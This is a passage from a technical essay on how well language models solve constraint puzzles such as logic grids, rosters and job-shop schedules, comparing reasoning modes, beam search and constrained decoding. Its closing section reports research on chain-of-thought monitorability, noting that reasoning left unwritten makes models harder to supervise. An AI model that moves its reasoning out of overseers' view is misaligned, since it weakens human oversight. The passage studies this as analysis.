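Most of the models in those puzzle experiments were small and had to answer directly. Commercial next-token models usually write out their working first, and a program can search the outputs of a model that doesn't. Both methods keep the left-to-right order, so any accuracy they recover is possible for a left-to-right model.

### GPT-5.4 in three modes

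Jeon and colleagues gave their three main tasks to GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026. In standard mode, they told it to output only the finished table. In the second mode, they added a worked example to the prompt and told the model to reason step by step first. For logic grids and rosters, they also told it to check its answer against every clue. In thinking mode, they reused the short prompt from standard mode and switched on the model's built-in reasoning. They also tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with thinking on.

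| Model and mode | ZebraLogic-Hard (%) | Nurse rosters (%) | Job-shop, optimal (%) | Median tokens, logic grids | Median tokens, job-shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, standard | 24.4 | 15.8 | 11.0 | 965 | 224 |
| GPT-5.4, prompted reasoning | 35.4 | 51.0 | 30.0 | 2,207 | 2,686 |
| GPT-5.4, thinking | 73.2 | 86.0 | 77.0 | 3,934 | 10,472 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, thinking | 54.4 | 34.4 | 27.8 | 11,000 | 11,758 |

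The prompts mention no code or other tools. The companies do not disclose how much reasoning the models were allowed, and the researchers did not vary it between puzzles.

Thinking tripled GPT-5.4's accuracy on logic grids and multiplied it by five on rosters and seven on job-shop problems. The true gap between direct answering and reasoning may be larger on logic grids, because GPT-5.4 probably did some working there in standard mode despite the instruction. It produced a median of 965 tokens, while the fine-tuned LLaMA needed only about 80 steps to write a grid. On job-shop problems, GPT-5.4's 224 tokens are much closer to a bare table.

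The number of tokens alone doesn't explain the gains. On logic grids, thinking mode used less than twice as many tokens as prompted reasoning but solved more than twice as many puzzles. In thinking mode, Gemini wrote nearly three times as much as GPT-5.4 but solved fewer puzzles. How a model uses its reasoning evidently matters too, and that probably depends on how the company trained it to reason.

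### Harder and larger problems

Thinking also made accuracy fall more slowly as the problems got harder. On the X-Large logic grids, GPT-5.4 solved none in standard mode, 3.2% with prompted reasoning and 58.4% with thinking. For the rosters, Jeon and colleagues measured difficulty by the number of conflicts the Z3 solver ran into. From the easiest quarter to the hardest, accuracy fell from 52.0% to zero in standard mode, from 91.2% to 14.4% with prompted reasoning, and only from 92.0% to 77.6% with thinking. Blackboard, which searches and revises on a canvas, fell from 95.2% to 59.2%. The thinking results show that a model can solve most of the hardest of these rosters with a transcript that only grows. They don't show that a scratchpad is better than a canvas, because Blackboard's model has only 8 billion parameters.

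On the easy logic grids, GPT-5.4 in thinking mode solved a smaller share of the Small puzzles (76.8%), which have under a thousand possible grids, than of the Medium ones (84.8%). The fine-tuned LLaMA, answering directly, solved 80.8% of the Small puzzles. Too little search is unlikely to explain why a reasoning model failed on nearly a quarter of such small puzzles. GPT-5.4 may have misread some of the clues or the required format. LLaMA had learned both from 30,000 solved examples. If so, part of Blackboard's lead over GPT-5.4 on this task (90.4% against 73.2%) also comes from practice with the puzzles.

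On job-shop problems, every method declined as the number of jobs and machines grew. The table gives the percentage of optimal schedules:

| Method | 3×3 | 4×4 | 5×5 | 6×6 | 8×8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, standard | 35 | 17 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4, prompted reasoning | 82 | 47 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4, thinking | 100 | 94 | 73 | 40 | 0 |
| LLaMA, beam search | 100 | 90 | 67 | 22 | 0 |
| LLaDA, Blackboard | 98 | 96 | 78 | 53 | 8 |

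A 3×3 problem has 216 ways to order the jobs on the machines, and an 8×8 problem has about 7 × 10³⁶. In thinking mode, GPT-5.4 found no optimal 8×8 schedules, although its valid ones were on average only 15% longer than the best possible. Blackboard found optimal schedules for 8% of the 8×8 problems, which is barely different. The percentages reported for this size are consistent with a set of as few as 13 problems, in which case 8% would be one schedule. The collapse at 8×8 is therefore not limited to models that write from left to right.

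These scores also predate OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, notes that Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which combines logic puzzles with tests of generalisation. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8%. ARC-AGI-3 contains no rosters or job-shop schedules, so Astra's score doesn't show how it would do on them. But after a jump that large, we can't take GPT-5.4's zero at 8×8 as a limit on newer models.

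### The dispute over Apple's puzzles

Researchers have argued before about what a fall to zero means. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models, including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on four puzzles that they could make larger one step at a time. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The others involved jumping checkers, crossing a river and stacking blocks. The models had to write out every move, and a simulator checked each one.

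The Apple researchers used puzzles because they could control the difficulty exactly and because the answers were less likely to be in the training data than those of well-known mathematics problems. On the easiest versions, models without long reasoning did as well as the reasoning models or better. Long reasoning helped on harder versions, but beyond a certain puzzle size every model's accuracy fell to zero. Near that point the reasoning models began to write less, even though they had tokens left. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi did not prevent their accuracy from falling to zero.

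Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which lists the model Claude Opus as a co-author. One objection was that some answers were too long for the token limit. The Tower of Hanoi with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 15 disks take 32,767. At ten tokens per move, the list alone would take about 330,000 tokens, five times the 64,000 that Apple allowed Claude. When Lawsen instead asked models for a short program that prints the moves, they wrote it correctly. But that is a weaker test, because the program is a textbook exercise of a few lines and the model doesn't have to carry it out.

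The other objection was that some of the river-crossing puzzles have no solution. In Apple's version, several pairs of people have to cross under rules about who may be left with whom. This is impossible for six or more pairs with a three-person boat, yet Apple scored every attempt as a failure. The objection is decisive for those puzzles, but it doesn't apply to Claude's failures with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves.

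Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reran both puzzles in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). When the river crossings were limited to solvable ones, models solved crossings with more than 100 pairs. On the Tower of Hanoi, models still had trouble at around eight disks, even when they could write the solution in stages. Eight disks take only 255 moves, so a limit on output length can't fully explain the trouble.

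Another rerun shows how much success depends on the procedure around the model. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson and colleagues made each move a separate task and chose it by a vote among several answers. Their system completed all 1,048,575 moves for 20 disks without a mistake. The model never had to read a long history, and the voting removed occasional errors before they could affect later moves.

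The Tower of Hanoi is a poor test of global constraints. A fixed rule determines each move, so a model that follows the rule never has to search or backtrack. The failures are better evidence of how reliably a model can repeat a simple procedure hundreds of times.

### Adding search to the fine-tuned LLaMA

Jeon and colleagues also tried to rescue their fine-tuned LLaMA, which had no scratchpad and solved 34.6% of ZebraLogic-Hard with greedy decoding. They tried three kinds of help:

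- Beam search kept the 8 or 64 most probable beginnings.
- In self-critique, the model listed the clues it thought its grid broke, then wrote a new grid.
- With exact feedback, a program listed the clues that the grid really broke, and the model wrote a new grid.

The last two could run for up to three rounds. The feedback program never revealed a correct cell.

| Method | Solved (%) | Computation compared with greedy |
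|---|---|---|
| greedy | 34.6 | 1 |
| beam search, 8 beginnings | 34.8 | 2.1 |
| beam search, 64 beginnings | 35.0 | 10.4 |
| self-critique | 26.2 | 7.3 |
| exact feedback | 36.6 | 2.5 |

The wider beam search solved only two more of the 500 puzzles than greedy decoding did. Keeping 64 beginnings is enough to follow every combination of six two-way choices, so beam search should have solved more puzzles if the right grid usually lost by a narrow margin at a few early cells. More likely, the model often gives a wrong grid a higher probability than the right one, or gives the right beginning such a low probability that the search drops it even when keeping 64. Either way, greedy decoding is not the main cause of these failures.

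Shah and colleagues got a very different result on Sudoku, where beam search with just five candidates helped considerably. Their model had learned to fill the easy cells first, so it probably produced better probabilities for the search.

The model solved 42 fewer puzzles overall with self-critique. Self-critique can lose a puzzle only when the model marks a correct grid as wrong and replaces it, as GPT-4 did when it criticised its own graph colourings. Exact feedback avoids this problem because the program never marks a correct grid as wrong. But it helped the model solve only ten of the 327 puzzles it had failed with greedy decoding, so knowing which clues were broken was rarely enough for the model to repair the grid.

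These results are weak evidence that next-token models in general can't revise. Jeon and colleagues gave LLaMA no training in revision, to keep its training matched to LLaDA's. During fine-tuning, LLaMA always wrote a grid straight after the clues and never saw a failed grid or a list of errors. LLaDA wasn't specifically trained to revise either, but it had learned to complete grids with any pattern of blanks, so a grid with one cell blanked out was a familiar input. When Giannoulis and colleagues trained a much smaller next-token model on transcripts that included dead ends, it learned to backtrack.

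Job-shop schedules gave a different result:

| Method | ZebraLogic-Hard (%) | Nurse rosters (%) | Job-shop, optimal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, greedy | 34.6 | 13.8 | 45.0 |
| LLaMA, beam search | 34.8 | 14.8 | 71.2 |
| LLaDA, greedy | 78.4 | 73.0 | 70.0 |

Beam search that kept ten partial schedules brought LLaMA level with greedy LLaDA on job-shop problems and within six points of GPT-5.4 in thinking mode. This closed a 25-point gap that might have been attributed to writing order, without changing that order or the training. Blackboard still did better, scoring 80.2% when it could choose among ten schedules.

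Jeon and colleagues think beam search helps here because a job-shop problem often has many optimal or nearly optimal schedules, so keeping several partial schedules is likely to preserve a good one. Each logic grid and roster has only one solution. If they are right, beam search might help more on ordinary rosters, which usually have many acceptable answers, than it did on these single-solution rosters.

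But search can still help when a problem has only one solution. Each of the route-planning problems had a single shortest route, yet choosing the best of ten samples helped LLaMA a great deal. LLaMA already found most of those routes with greedy decoding, so it probably gave the correct route a fairly high probability even when it missed it, and a program could identify the shortest route in the sample by adding up distances. More sampling or a wider beam can only recover answers that the model already gives a reasonable probability.

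### Blocking tokens and looking ahead

A program can also enforce constraints while the model writes. In constrained decoding, it checks each possible next token against a set of rules, sets the probability of forbidden tokens to zero, and rescales the rest so that they add up to one. This works well for rules about form, such as requiring every opening bracket to have a closing one. It works less well for global constraints, because a token can obey every rule so far and still leave no valid way to finish.

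The three-slot puzzle shows the difference. Suppose the program samples from the imperfect model in the first section and blocks any name that would repeat an earlier one or break a clue.

1. The model chooses Cal with probability 0.55. No rule forbids it.
2. Only Ben may follow Cal, so the program blocks Ann and writes Ben.
3. Only Ann is left, and she can't be last. The program blocks her too, and no token remains.

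If the model starts with Ann instead, the program keeps Ben out of the second slot and the answer is correct. Constrained decoding therefore succeeds 45% of the time, compared with 40% without it. The program can start again after each dead end, which would take 2.2 attempts on average here. In a large roster, nearly every attempt might reach a dead end.

In *SEM-CTRL*, Albinhassan, Madhyastha and Russo deal with dead ends by adding Monte Carlo tree search over tokens. The search tries out continuations of a text, scores where they lead, and spends more of its later attempts on the promising ones. Their rules can describe an output's meaning as well as its grammar, such as which actions are possible at a given point in a plan. They report that the method helps guarantee valid answers from ordinary language models without fine-tuning. On tasks including planning and combinatorial reasoning,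 it let small models outperform larger ones and the reasoning model o4-mini. The guarantee, like a solver's, covers only the rules that someone has written down.

Another approach, GenCP, combines a language model with a constraint solver and treats each word of a text as a variable. The model proposes the 50 most likely next tokens, and the solver rules out those that break a constraint, backtracking if none is left. As we saw with the three-slot puzzle, solvers save work by ruling out values for variables they have not reached yet. Bonlarron, De Maria and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Language Model Meets Constraint Propagation* that a left-to-right model limits this solver, because the model proposes no candidate words for later positions and so leaves nothing there to rule out.

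Suppose a sentence has room for ten more letters and needs exactly two more words. Without a preview of possible last words, the solver has to choose the next word and then check whether any last word fits. If a preview shows that the last word may well have three letters, the solver can look for a seven-letter word now. Bonlarron and colleagues used BERT, a small masked language model, to preview candidates for upcoming words, while a left-to-right model still proposed candidates for the next word.

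| Text required | BERT preview | Left-to-right model calls | BERT calls | Backtracks | Texts found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| one sentence of 82 characters | no | 456 | 0 | 211 | 4 |
| | yes | 359 | 32 | 170 | 10 |
| two sentences of 60 characters, with 10–15 words each | no | 446 | 0 | 136 | 3 |
| | yes | 341 | 40 | 193 | 6 |
| two sentences of 72–74 characters, with 14 words each | no | 466 | 0 | 447 | 0 |
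| | yes | 422 | 12 | 258 | 2 |

The preview roughly doubled the number of texts found on the first two tasks, with fewer calls overall, and made the third possible. This supports the idea that the inference interface matters, because the same left-to-right model did better once the solver had access to possible later words. But the numbers are very small, and BERT also added its own information about language. Satisfying the constraint doesn't ensure good prose. One of the 60-character sentences was "With an arm raised in triumph, he raised himself once again."

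A third method revises a finished draft. Kathuria and Kumar (2026), in *Leveraging Pretrained Language Models as Energy Functions for Glauber Dynamics Text Diffusion*, start with a pretrained model that can both continue a text and fill in blanks. The model writes a draft from left to right, then goes through it in a fixed shuffled order, replacing each token with one chosen in the light of all the others. In statistical physics, this kind of one-at-a-time resampling is called Glauber dynamics. If f(x) is the energy of a text x, a standard version accepts a proposed change with probability

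min(1, exp(f(old text) − f(new text)))

The program always accepts a change that lowers the energy and sometimes accepts one that raises it. If each broken constraint adds 5 to the energy, the program accepts a change that breaks one more constraint with a probability of e⁻⁵, or 0.7%. In the three-slot puzzle, where replacing one name always produces a duplicate, the program may therefore take a long time to get from a wrong order to the right one.

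Kathuria and Kumar report that their method outperforms masked diffusion models, and therefore ordinary next-token models, on the Sudoku and zebra puzzles that Kim and colleagues used. The method requires two to four times as many model calls as writing the text once. In a separate test, one revised text was at least as good as the better of two ordinary drafts produced with the same total compute. But they also trained the pretrained model further with a diffusion loss, so the gains don't come from added search alone.

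Constrained decoding, SEM-CTRL and GenCP all need machine-readable rules, and a solver could use those rules to search for a roster directly. These methods make more sense when the answer also has to be good prose or depends on a model's general knowledge, as with a sentence of exactly 82 characters.

### Reasoning that models do not write down

Models have also become better at answering without a scratchpad. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines this because unwritten reasoning makes models harder to supervise. One of its findings is that a model reasons better without a scratchpad if its base model, meaning the model before any later training, has lower perplexity. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts ordinary text:

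perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. The sum is the ordinary next-token loss. So the training objective that Bachmann and Nagarajan blame for poor lookahead seems to produce better unwritten reasoning as models get better at predicting the next token. This is compatible with the path-star results, because ordinary text contains many easy predictions from which a model can build up to harder ones, while the original path-star task contained none.

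draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, gathers further evidence of a strong correlation between perplexity and performance without written reasoning. The correlation doesn't prove that better prediction is the cause. Companies usually lower perplexity by training larger models on more data, and a larger model may reason better for other reasons, such as having more layers.

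OpenAI found that some architectural changes improve reasoning without a scratchpad. draganover says the same of looped Transformers, which run the same layers several times before producing a token. Looping gives a model more sequential steps without adding parameters. GPT-6 Astra reportedly uses looping.

Greater depth may explain only a small part of the progress so far. 机器之心's Chinese article *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链* reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, puts the computation depth of current frontier models, including Astra, within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If he is right, newer models must have learned to do more with a similar number of sequential steps.

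A shorter scratchpad doesn't prove that the reasoning is now hidden, though. According to 机器之心's summary, Raschka's explanation is that stronger models write less because they make fewer mistakes and backtrack less. Within the GPT-5.6 family, Luna needs 80% more tokens than Sol to reach similar performance.

Models are getting better at reasoning without writing it out, so a low score for direct answering is a poor guide to what later models can do. Better pretraining doesn't remove the TC⁰ limit on a single pass, but that limit doesn't imply a particular puzzle size at which a real model must fail, and training can greatly increase the size at which models do fail. On some tasks that size has increased slowly so far, as GPT-5.4's path-star results with reasoning off showed.
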